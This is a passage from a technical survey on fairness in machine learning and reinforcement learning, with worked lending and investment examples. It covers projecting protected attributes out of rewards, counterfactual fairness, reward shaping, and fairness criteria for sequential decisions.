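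A few extreme scores can also satisfy the requirement. Suppose nine out of ten applicants in one group score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine out of ten in the other group score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average zero, but a cut-off of zero accepts 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Lohaus and colleagues saw flexible classifiers satisfy a fairness requirement in a similar way. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, a standard test that uses US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Tightening the requirement did not change the difference in acceptance rates for the most flexible classifiers, but it worked better for simple ones.

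An alternative to projection is a penalty that can favour either group, depending on its strength. Under mild conditions, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates provably changes continuously with this strength. If one setting favours the majority and another favours the minority, some setting in between gives equal rates, and a computer can search for it.

Zero covariance with group membership guarantees equal acceptance rates if it applies to the decision instead of the score. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out that two yes-or-no variables with zero covariance are independent. If a share π of applicants belongs to the minority, the covariance between acceptance and membership is π(1 − π) times the difference in acceptance rates, so the covariance is zero exactly when the rates are equal. But a yes-or-no decision is not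 a linear function of the features, so projecting the reward cannot enforce this condition.

A projection estimated from data will usually leave some group information behind. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, bound the effect of such leftovers. Their method lets a neural network's final layer use only some of its internal features and pushes information about the group into the others. If the final layer is linear, the gap between two groups' average outputs is at most

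c · M · √(K·n) · √H

where M is the largest weight, K is the number of outputs, n is the number of features the final layer uses, and H measures the linear dependence between those features and the group. The factor c can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the population, which is about 28 for a group that makes up 5%. The bound is therefore loosest for small minorities. It also concerns average outputs, so even a bound of zero would allow the acceptance rates of 15.9% and 30.9% above.

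Non-linear rewards can bring back a gap in averages that projection has removed. If a feature has an average of 0 in both groups and standard deviations of 1 and 2, its square has averages of 1 and 4. A neural network that computes something like a square can therefore use residualised features to distinguish the groups. Aliverti and colleagues partly address this by adding products of features to the data before residualising it, but this step removes correlations only for the products they include.

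### When zero correlation gives counterfactual fairness

A reward is counterfactually fair if it would give the same applicant the same score in the other group. Suppose that, because of housing discrimination, belonging to the minority lowers every applicant's postcode score by 1.6 and has no effect on q. Moving an applicant from the majority to the minority then changes the features by d = (0, −1.6, 2). As the invariance proof shows, any reward with no component along d gives the applicant the same score in both groups. Mean-difference removal, residualisation and the removal of both directions therefore achieve counterfactual fairness here. Coordinate deletion fails because the applicant would still lose 1.6 points through postcode.

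This works only because the effect is the same for everyone. Suppose discrimination lowers the postcode score by 3.2 for half of the applicants and has no effect on the others. The average effect is still 1.6, and residualisation still gives (2, 1, 0.8). But moving to the minority would now make half of the applicants lose 1.6 points and the other half gain 1.6. The group averages are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the reward is counterfactually fair.

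In *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, Chen and Zhu (2024) look for conditions under which zero correlation is enough for counterfactual fairness. Their method, Orthogonal to Bias, combines residualisation with the compression step from Aliverti and colleagues, and handles several attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age. Their theorem assumes that the attributes and the other features are jointly normal. Zero correlation then splits the covariance matrix into two blocks, so the joint density is the product of the attributes' density and the features' density, and the two are independent. Chen and Zhu conclude that any predictor based on the features alone, linear or not, is counterfactually fair.

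In a 2025 revision, Chen and Zhu extend the result to elliptical distributions, which include the normal and others with heavier tails. Outside the normal case, zero correlation guarantees only that the features' averages do not vary with the attribute, not that the features are independent of it. The extended theorem is therefore weaker. It covers predictors that depend only on averages, and it holds only in the limit of infinite data.

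Neither theorem covers race or sex recorded as categories, because a variable with two values cannot be part of a jointly normal distribution or of the elliptical distributions that the revision assumes. Going from independence to counterfactual fairness also requires another assumption. Suppose family income is normally distributed, and each person has a random draw ε from a normal distribution with an average of zero. A feature equals ε if the family's income is above average and −ε if it is below. This feature is independent of income and jointly normal with it. But if the family's income had been on the other side of the average, the feature would have had the opposite sign, and a decision based on it could have changed.

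The argument is sound when the attribute only adds a fixed amount to each feature, as membership does in p = −0.8z + noise. Residualisation then subtracts exactly what the attribute added, without requiring normality. Chen and Zhu discuss a linear model of this kind as one case that meets their assumptions, but the result holds because the model is linear.

On the Florida re-arrest data, the measure of counterfactual unfairness was 0.227 for a logistic regression that used every variable, 0.141 for one that left out race and 0.006 for one trained on the transformed data. Accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.7%. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, the measure is the average shift in predicted scores between groups, which is close to what residualisation removes by design.

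The gains were smaller for continuous attributes, where Chen and Zhu used a four-layer neural network. In data on violent crime in American communities, with an ethnic group's share of the population as the attribute, Orthogonal to Bias reduced unfairness from 0.235 to 0.105. A method based on adversarial training, in which two networks compete, reduced it to 0.007 with about the same prediction error. On simulated car-insurance prices, Orthogonal to Bias reduced unfairness only from 0.141 to 0.131. A neural network can use the non-linear dependence that residualisation leaves behind, which may explain part of the difference.

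### Features that predict both repayment and group

Projection costs little accuracy when the directions that predict the group say nothing about the outcome. Often they overlap. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, separate the directions that predict only the target from the s directions that predict both the target and the attribute. They start with a projection that keeps only the unshared directions, then restore the shared ones one at a time. After they restore m of them, the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of

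Δ(m) + σ²

Here σ² is noise that no predictor can remove, and Δ(m) is the error caused by the missing directions. The paper proves that Δ(m) never rises as m grows and reaches zero when all s shared directions are restored.

In the postcode example, suppose the bank wants to predict 2q + p plus noise of variance 0.25, and that groups and postcodes vary as before, so that p has a total variance of 1. The best prediction from q alone has a mean squared error of 1.25. Adding p reduces the error to 0.25 but brings back the gap of −1.6. Adding residualised postcode instead gives an error of 0.89 with no gap, because it keeps only the postcode differences within each group. But to compute it, the bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

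Shi and colleagues also state that predictions are fully independent of the attribute when m = 0. This requires the features in the remaining directions to be independent of those in the removed ones, and in the postcode example they are not. Since z is one of the features, its own direction carries all the information about the group, so removing that direction just deletes the z coordinate. Postcode remains among the features, and the gap is still −1.6.

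In their simulations, with ten features and six shared directions, restoring shared directions reduced the overall prediction error but increased the difference in error between the groups. The same pattern appeared when they added a non-linear term that broke the method's assumptions. They then tested the method on the Adult data, with sex as the attribute, and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, with age above or below 25 as the attribute:

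| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap in positive predictions | Bank: accuracy | Bank: gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 84.9% | 17.4 points | 91.2% | 6.7 points |
| Removing every direction that predicts the attribute | 70.5% | 4.3 points | 70.8% | 1.0 points |
| Restoring some shared directions | 76.9% | 3.8 points | 89.7% | 0.5 points |

Restoring some shared directions gave better accuracy than removing them all, and a slightly smaller gap. However, about three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and almost nine in ten of the bank's clients turned down the offer. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone would therefore be nearly as accurate as the best fair result on each dataset, and would leave no gap.

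*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) helps to explain how a method can improve both accuracy and fairness. It proves a limit on how much predictive signal features can retain at a given level of unfairness. At that limit, retaining more signal always increases unfairness. Three established methods for learning fair features all stayed within the limit, but most of their results fell well short of it, which leaves room to improve both accuracy and fairness.

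### Equal error rates

If groups really repay at different rates, a bank may prefer to equalise error rates across groups instead of average scores. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and equalised odds also requires them among applicants who would default. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) derives equalised odds by extending the idea of orthogonality to non-linear classifiers. Two linear classifiers are orthogonal if their weight vectors are at right angles. Two non-linear classifiers are orthogonal, in the paper's definition, if their predictions are independent among people who have the same outcome.

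Their method starts with an ordinary classifier and a "totally unfair" one that predicts repayment from group membership alone. It then divides out the contribution of the group. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is

corrected odds = overall odds × applicant's odds ÷ group's odds

In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, or 70% overall. The odds of repayment are therefore 4 and 1.5 for the two groups, and 2.33 overall. A forecast of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. For an applicant from the group with the 60% rate, the corrected odds are 3 × 2.33 / 1.5 = 4.67, or a probability of 82%. For an applicant from the other group, the same forecast becomes 64%. The correction needs no retraining, but it treats two applicants with the same forecast differently because of their group.

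Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected classifier satisfies equalised odds if the features can be split into group membership and a remainder that is independent of membership among people with the same outcome. Real data may not allow such a split, and the ordinary classifier may also be inaccurate. On the Adult data, the correction reduced their measure of unequal error rates from 0.20 to 0.12 and accuracy from 84.5% to 81.6%. An adversarial method did better on both, with 0.07 and 84.0%. On a smaller German credit dataset, with age as the attribute, the correction reduced the measure from 0.33 to 0.18 and accuracy only from 76.0% to 75.4%. The adversarial method reduced the measure to 0.17, but accuracy fell to 73.0%.

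## What projection guarantees when decisions follow one another

In a sequence of decisions, whether projection guarantees equal treatment depends on what happens after each decision. If neither the projected reward nor the transition probabilities depend on a person's group, at least one best policy does not depend on it either. If the transition probabilities differ between groups, the best policy can favour one group even though the reward does not depend on group. The effect of a projection can also depend on which of several equivalent rewards the system learned.

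### The return as a dot product

A policy's occupancy measure is the vector η from the earlier discussion of reward tables, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later times discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

Suppose a bank lends twice to an applicant with a good credit record. The applicant then defaults, and the bank refuses a third loan because the record is now poor. With γ = 0.9, the entry of η for lending on a good record is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the entry for refusing on a poor record is 0.9² = 0.81. If the reward table R has 0.05 for each loan and 0 for the refusal, the return η·R is 1.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.095.

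The transition probabilities limit which occupancy measures are possible. The discounted number of visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of transitions into it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the measures satisfying these equations form a polytope whose corners all belong to deterministic policies. Because the return η·R is linear in η, some corner always has the highest return. Projecting R does not change the polytope, but it can change which corner is best.

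This weakens the invariance proof from the single-decision case. Applied to the reward table, the proof shows that PR gives the same return to two policies whose occupancy measures differ only along protected directions. Suppose the protected direction compares loans to minority and majority applicants with a good record, as in the earlier lending example. Moving one loan from the majority to the minority changes η along this direction. But the move also affects both applicants' later credit records, which changes other entries of η, and the proof does not cover those changes.

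### When some best policy does not depend on group

Write a state as s = (x, z), where z is the protected attribute and x is everything else. Let f(s) be the same state with z flipped, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The positive result has two conditions, which must hold for all states and actions:

R(f(s), a) = R(s, a)

T(f(s′) | f(s), a) = T(s′ | s, a)

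The proof computes the value of each action step by step. Let Q₀ be zero everywhere, and let

Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Qₙ(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Suppose Qₙ is the same for s and f(s), as Q₀ is. Flipping z in every state only reorders the list of states, so the sum for f(s) can run over f(s′) instead of s′:

Qₙ₊₁(f(s), a) = R(f(s), a) + γ Σ T(f(s′) | f(s), a) maxₐ′ Qₙ(f(s′), a′)

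By the two conditions and the assumption about Qₙ, every term on the right equals the matching term for s. So Qₙ₊₁ is also the same for s and f(s), and by induction the same is true of every Qₙ. With γ below 1, these functions converge to Q\*, the return from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q\*, and breaks ties by a fixed order of actions, is therefore optimal and does not depend on z.

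*SIGMA* (2026) uses this argument for traffic control. The general result also covers symmetries that change the actions. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) give the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where the response to a fall to the left should mirror the response to a fall to the right. Flipping a protected attribute is simpler because it doesn't change the actions. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that an engineer can then merge each pair of states, solve the smaller problem and use the solution in the original one. Under these conditions, a bank can hide the attribute from its policy without losing any return.

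Ties between actions limit the result. If lending and refusing have equal value for some credit record, a policy that lends to majority applicants with that record and refuses minority applicants with the same record is also optimal. Projection can create such ties by removing the only difference between two actions. To rule out group-dependent choices, an engineer has to restrict the policy as well as the reward.

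The groups can also start in different states. If minority applicants are more likely to begin with poor credit records, a policy based only on the record will refuse them more often.

Coordinate deletion meets the condition on the reward if flipping the attribute changes only that one feature. Mean-difference removal usually does not meet the condition. In the postcode example, this method left a bonus of 0.2 for minority applicants, which adds up to 2 over an infinite sequence of acceptances with γ = 0.9.

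For a reward table, removing one protected direction is rarely enough. Suppose the reward for lending in the minority is 4 on a good record and 0 on a poor one, while in the majority it is 2 on either. Both groups' rewards total 4, so removing the direction that compares the totals changes nothing, although the groups' rewards differ on each record. The condition requires removing one direction for every pair of matching entries, which replaces both entries in each pair with their average, here 3 for a good record and 1 for a poor one. Van der Pol and colleagues use the same kind of averaging to project a neural network's weights onto those that respect a symmetry.

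### When the same action has different results

Suppose an organisation can invest 5 in training a person and receives 10 if the person succeeds. People in group A succeed with probability 0.6 and people in group B with probability 0.4, perhaps because employers discriminate against group B. Without discounting, the expected returns are

Group A: 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1

Group B: 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1

The reward is −5 for investing, 10 for success and 0 for failure in both groups. Not investing returns 0, and only in group A does investing return more than that on average, so the best policy invests only in group A. Coordinate deletion leaves the reward unchanged because the reward puts no weight on group. The example meets every condition of the proof above except the one on the transitions.

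Mean-difference removal does change this reward. Investing in someone has the occupancy measure (1, 0.6, 0.4) for group A and (1, 0.4, 0.6) for group B, where the entries are for investing, success and failure. The difference is (0, 0.2, −0.2), and removing that direction from (−5, 10, 0) gives (−5, 5, 5). The groups' returns are now equal, but the new reward is the same for success and failure. Investing therefore returns 0 even for someone certain to succeed, the same as not investing, so the organisation could still invest only in group A.

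Even with unequal transitions, the best policy treats the groups differently only when the reward for success is between 8.33 and 12.50. Above this range, investing is worthwhile in both groups, and below it, in neither.

Small differences in transitions can add up over a long sequence. Suppose the reward does not depend on group, and let δ be the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of next outcomes. Let D be the largest difference between Q\* for s and for f(s). One step of the Q\* equation gives D ≤ γ(D + δL), where L is the gap between the best and worst state values. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then L is at most 1/(1 − γ), and so

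D ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9, nearly the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, it is 99, so the bound guarantees almost nothing over long horizons.

### Rewards that rank policies identically

Projection starts from a particular learned reward, but many different rewards lead to the same decisions. One way to produce them is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

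R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless sequence with bounded potentials, the discounted additions cancel except for the first:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. This also holds without discounting if every sequence ends in a state with potential 0.

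Engineers use shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows what can go wrong when the added reward doesn't come from a potential. A simulated bicycle loses 1 for every step and receives 100 at the goal. If an engineer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the added reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back earns −1 − 3 = −4, and the two steps together earn −2, the same as before shaping.

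*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. When the transition probabilities are known, reward can also be moved between the possible next states without changing the optimal policies, as long as its average stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution.

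The projection that Karwowski and colleagues apply to rewards removes the shaping. Their matrix A has one row for each state and expresses the visit-counting equations as Aη = ν, where ν holds the starting probabilities. For any potential Φ,

(AᵀΦ)(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′)

which is the average shaping term with its sign reversed. The columns of Aᵀ therefore span every possible shaping term. These terms cannot affect the ranking because η·(AᵀΦ) = (Aη)·Φ = ν·Φ, which is the same for every policy. With 100 states and three actions in each, the reward table has 300 entries, but only 200 dimensions matter for ranking policies. Those 200 dimensions form the policy-relevant subspace.

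Skalse and colleagues prove that this orthogonal projection returns the shortest equivalent reward. The angle between two projected rewards is zero exactly when they rank policies identically, and a small angle limits how much return a system can lose by maximising one reward instead of the other. The distance between the original tables provides no such guarantee. The earlier proof that projection finds the nearest admissible reward uses that distance, so it does not show that the new decisions are close to the old ones.

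### The result can depend on which reward the system learned

Suppose a system starts in state s and can go to x, with reward 1, or to y, with reward 0. It then leaves x or y with reward 0, and the sequence ends. Without discounting, x is the better choice. Shaping with a potential of 2 at y and 0 everywhere else changes the reward for going to y to 2 and the reward for leaving it to −2, so both routes keep the same returns.

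Suppose an engineer decides that leaving y is the protected coordinate and sets its reward to zero:

| Reward | Go to x | Go to y | Leave x | Leave y | Return via x | Return via y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original after deletion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped after deletion | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Deletion changes nothing in the original version but makes y the best choice in the shaped one. An engineer could not determine which version was right from choices between the two complete routes, because the returns are identical in both versions.

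The investment example has the same problem with group membership. An equivalent reward gives the expected profit at the moment of investing, which is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and nothing afterwards. This reward depends on group and the reward of −5 and 10 does not, yet they give every policy the same return. Averaging matching entries leaves the −5 and 10 version unchanged, and the best policy still invests only in group A. Averaging 1 and −1 gives 0, so for both groups investing is no better or worse than not investing. An audit that checks whether entries in the reward table depend on group would flag only the version with 1 and −1.

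Some algorithms are designed to find equivalent rewards of this kind. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that repeatedly adjust a reward, without changing the underlying problem, until choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. Such a reward includes each action's long-run consequences, which can differ by group.

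Removing a single direction b gives equivalent results for all equivalent rewards only if b is orthogonal to every shaping term or is itself a shaping term. Let b have length one and let F be a shaping term. The projection turns F into F − (b·F)b, which has no effect on the ranking only if it is still a shaping term. If b is orthogonal to every shaping term, b·F is zero and F doesn't change. Otherwise b·F is nonzero for some F, so b must itself be a shaping term, and removing it changes no decisions. In the example, the direction for leaving y meets neither condition.

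Averaging over the two groups avoids the problem when the groups have the same transition probabilities. Averaging a shaping term then gives the shaping term of the averaged potential, so equivalent rewards stay equivalent. The symmetry proof requires the same condition on the transitions.

An engineer could also convert the learned reward to a standard form before removing anything. Both versions of the x and y reward project onto the same policy-relevant vector, (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25), and x remains the best choice after the last entry is deleted. But there are many standard forms. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the orthogonal one is the smallest and that others use non-orthogonal maps. One form from Skalse and colleagues subtracts each state's value under a fixed policy and adds the value of the next state. If that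 policy picks x or y at random, the result is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). Deleting the rewards for both moves from s then leaves x and y tied in this form, while the same deletion in the orthogonal form leaves x as the best choice.

### Means mistaken for ends

People's choices usually reflect what they expect to happen later as well as what they value now. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model a person comparing two short sequences of events. The person judges each sequence by adding its rewards to the value of its final state, meaning the further reward they expect from there. Standard reward learning assumes that people consider only the rewards inside the sequence.

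Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what standard learning infers from such choices. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states. The choice between moving to s₁ and s₂ then depends on the difference in value, V(s₁) − V(s₂), but the learning method treats this difference as one in reward. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. If people compare longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

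This can reverse the intended behaviour. Their example has a common state with reward 0, a middle state with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward, M. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability, ε. From the middle state, the system can stay or move on to the goal, which leads back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy averages a reward of 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the middle state is 5 instead of −1, staying there earns a learned reward of 5 per step, while moving on to the goal averages 1.03. The system therefore stays in the middle state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

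Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a system trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of using it to reach a key. They also say that their formal definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real systems, so the theorem about their three-state example does not show how common the problem is.

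Adding a value term to a reward does not change the best policy if the term has the form γV(s′) − V(s), known as potential shaping. The learned reward in the theorem lacks the − V(s) part, so it can change the best policy.

A state's value can also differ by group. Suppose the people who supply the training data choose between investing in someone from group A and someone from group B. They care only about money and know the success rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so they value the two investments at 1 and −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose group A 88% of the time. Standard learning then assigns 2 more reward to the act of investing in group A. If the learned reward also includes 10 for success, a system that maximises it counts group A's advantage twice, once when it invests and again when more people in group A succeed. Projection can remove the extra reward for investing in group A,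 but not the advantage from its higher success rate.

The same choices, and so the same gap of 2 in the learned reward, could have other causes:

| Reason for preferring group A | Actual success rates | Best policy after removing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of investing in group B | Equal | Need not depend on group |
| False belief that group B fails more often | Equal | Need not depend on group |
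| True belief that group B fails more often | 0.6 and 0.4 | Can still favour group A |

In the first two rows, removing the gap makes the reward meet its condition again, and the transitions already meet theirs. Projection therefore works against both prejudice and false stereotypes, provided the rest of the learned reward does not depend on group. In the last row, a system that learns the real success rates can arrive at the same preference again. To tell which row applies, an engineer would need not only the learned reward but also data on how people in each group fare after receiving the investment.

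Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the value function as two separate functions. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left re-enters on the right, so the person prefers a move to the left, away from the treasure. Their method attributes this preference to the value function and still recovers the right reward. Applied to the investment choices, it would place beliefs about success rates, true or false, in the value function and leave dislike of group B in the reward, where projection could remove it. Their proof assumes that people expect the effects of any short sequence to fade eventually. Training that permanently changes someone's career would not fit that assumption.

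## Fairness criteria for sequential decisions compared with projection

Coordinate deletion and mean-difference removal meet few of the criteria for fairness over time unless both groups start from the same position and respond to decisions in the same way. Value-of-information fairness is the closest match to projection. It applies to the reward itself and depends on whether knowing someone's group would help to maximise that reward.

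### Equal returns for each group

Wen and colleagues define demographic parity over time using the applicant's reward, ρ, which in their lending model is 1 for a loan and 0 for a denial. Its discounted total must have the same average in both groups:

E[Σₜ γᵗρ(sₜ, aₜ) | majority] = E[Σₜ γᵗρ(sₜ, aₜ) | minority]

If nobody changes group, parity is a condition on the occupancy measure η. Let b be a vector with one entry for each action in each state. In majority states the entry is ρ divided by the majority's share of the population, and in minority states it is −ρ divided by the minority's share. Parity means η·b = 0. Removing b from the reward table R by orthogonal projection makes R·b = 0, which neither implies parity nor follows from it.

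Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in the majority and 60 in the minority have good credit records. In both groups, the bank earns 1 on a loan to an applicant with a good record and loses 2 on a loan to one with a poor record. The two groups' entries cancel in R·b, so it is already zero and projection changes nothing. The bank lends to 80% of the majority and 60% of the minority, for a profit of 140.

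The most profitable policy with equal rates lends to 60 people in each group, for a profit of 120. It refuses a quarter of the majority applicants with good records and gives the minority nothing extra. A penalty of 1 on every majority loan would make the bank indifferent about those applicants, but would not make it accept exactly three-quarters of them. No reward could make it do that, because at least one optimal policy is always deterministic.

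Wen and colleagues prove that the best fair policy sometimes has to be random. They find it by solving a linear programme over η, with parity added as a linear constraint. They also prove that a fair policy may not exist. However, one always exists when ρ depends only on the action, because the bank can then lend to everyone with the same probability.

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, instead compare the groups' returns from the decision-maker's own reward, which must differ by at most ε. They bound this difference by a distance d between a state in one group and a state in the other:

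d = difference in reward + γ × distance between the next states

The second term averages d itself over the best matching of possible next states. If the two groups have the same transitions and face the same policy, but their rewards differ by up to 0.1 at each step, their returns can differ by up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.9. Projection can directly reduce only the first term. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues address both terms by adding a learned, group-specific correction to the reward and adjusting what the decision-maker observes, for example by letting a bank override a credit score.

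Mean-difference removal makes the groups' average scores equal, but the returns depend on whom the bank accepts. In the earlier example, both groups have an average score of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A bank that accepts everyone with a positive score accepts half of each group, but its average reward per applicant is 0.40 from the first group and 0.80 from the second.

### Equal treatment at every step

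Two groups can have the same discounted total even if one receives its benefits later. Suppose a bank lends to 90% of the majority and nobody else in the first round, then to all of the minority and nobody else in the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both groups have a discounted total of 0.9.

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, rule this out by requiring parity at each step t:

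P(aₜ = 1 | majority) = P(aₜ = 1 | minority)

Their equal-opportunity version compares only people who are qualified at that step, such as those who would repay. Both versions allow a different policy for each group. If ρ depends only on the action, parity at every step guarantees Wen and colleagues' parity, since equal terms have equal sums. But parity at every step is harder to compute, because its constraints are quadratic instead of linear.

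Coordinate deletion does not guarantee parity, since the bank that lends to 80% of one group and 60% of the other violates it at the first step. Deletion does guarantee parity if the two groups also start with the same mix of records and have the same transitions, and the bank does not break ties by group. The groups then have the same distribution of records at every step. Equal opportunity also requires the records to be equally accurate for both groups. Suppose 90% of the majority applicants who would repay have good records, but only 60% of the minority applicants who would repay do. A bank that lends only to applicants with good records then accepts 90% of the majority applicants who would repay and 60% of the minority applicants who would.

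Mean-difference removal fails stepwise parity whenever the groups' scores have different spreads and the cut-off isn't at the average. Even if it equalised acceptance rates, it could violate equal opportunity, which can conflict with parity when groups repay at different rates.

### Never favouring a worse action

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in a paper also titled *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, compare actions instead of groups. An action could be hiring from one population or from another. Their criterion applies to every decision, including those the system makes while it is still learning:

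if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), then π(a | s) ≥ π(a′ | s)

The system must never choose an action more often than one with a higher long-run value, and it must choose actions of equal long-run value equally often.

This can make learning extremely slow. Imagine a row of 20 states with two actions, one that moves forward a state and one that returns to the start. Every state has a reward of 0.5 except the last, where the reward is either 0.5 or 1. If it is 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, and the system must choose them equally often. The system has no evidence of which reward is correct until it reaches the last state, so it has to choose at random until it happens to make 19 forward moves in a row. This takes about a million steps on average, compared with 19 for a system that is allowed to always move forward. With n states and k actions, the time grows as kⁿ.

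Jabbari and colleagues consider two weaker versions of the fairness criterion. The first allows a worse action to be slightly more likely than a better one, but learning time is still exponential in the number of states. The second forbids the system only from favouring substantially worse actions. This makes learning time polynomial in the number of states, but still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With two actions, the exponential term 2^(1/(1 − γ)) is about 1,000 when γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ = 0.99.

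The criterion takes the system's reward as given. If the reward penalises minority applicants, refusing them can have a higher Q\* than accepting them, and a system that refuses them then satisfies the criterion. For any reward, at least one optimal policy satisfies it. With either kind of projection, the system therefore meets the criterion when Q\* is computed from the new reward and the system breaks ties at random.

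Removing a protected attribute from a reward can make a system violate a fairness criterion that forbids favoring worse actions, if the original reward determines which actions are worse. Suppose a minority candidate leads a majority candidate by 1 on qualifications, but a prejudiced reward deducts 2 for minority membership. After the membership coordinate is deleted, the system hires the minority candidate, who scores lower under the original reward. This is a fault only if the original reward measured merit correctly.

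Jabbari and colleagues call their criterion necessary but not sufficient for fairness. It permits "conditional discrimination", in which a system favours group A when A is better and chooses at random when B is better. The criterion is compatible with parity of loan offers, since a bank that tosses a coin for every application satisfies both, but satisfying both can reduce the bank's profit.

### Fair actions and fair outcomes

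Equal treatment does not guarantee equal results. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two drivers from different groups who have similar profiles and pay the same premium, but whose insurer approves one group's claims less often. They also found, in data on an entrepreneurship training programme, that one group was nearly 20% less likely than another to secure an internship.

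They define separate criteria for actions and outcomes. For two people with the same record x, from groups s and s′:

Actions: π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x)

Outcomes: E[Y | s, x] = E[Y | s′, x]

where Y is the result for the person under policy π. Coordinate deletion is enough for the first criterion if the transitions are the same in both groups and the system does not break ties by group. Under these conditions, the outcomes are the same too. If success rates differ, as in the earlier investment example, even a policy that invests in everyone produces unequal outcomes. Mean-difference removal usually fails the action criterion because it leaves a bonus for one group. It doesn't guarantee equal outcomes either, since in the investment example it left the organisation free to invest only in group A.

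Bian and colleagues work out when a policy can satisfy both criteria. Suppose it takes action 1 with probability p for everyone with record x. Let g₁ be the gap between the groups' outcomes under action 1, and g₀ the gap under action 0. The outcomes are equal if

p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₀ = 0

This is possible only if neither group does better under both actions. If a group does worse by 0.2 with training and better by 0.1 without it, the only solution is p = 1/3. If it does worse either way, no policy satisfies both criteria. Bian and colleagues look for policies where reducing either kind of unfairness would increase the other, and choose the one with the highest value.

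Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, use "action fairness" for a stricter requirement. The policy must ignore group membership, and its decisions must be statistically independent of it. A bank that lends to everyone with a good record passes Bian and colleagues' test but fails this one if 80% of one group and 60% of the other have good records. For outcomes, Frauen and colleagues require group averages to differ by no more than a chosen amount.

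### Counterfactual fairness over time

In Bian and colleagues' example, Nancy scored 59 on an admissions test but would have scored 50 as a man. Counterfactual fairness requires the policy to give her the same chance of admission in both cases. If the policy must also treat men and women with the same score alike, a man with 59 and a man with 50 both have the same chance as Nancy, so the policy has to ignore the difference between the two scores.

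In a sequence, group membership can affect later records through earlier decisions. The natural extension is to require, for each person and every step t, that

P(aₜ = a in group s) = P(aₜ = a in group s′)

where each probability comes from the whole history the person would have had in that group.

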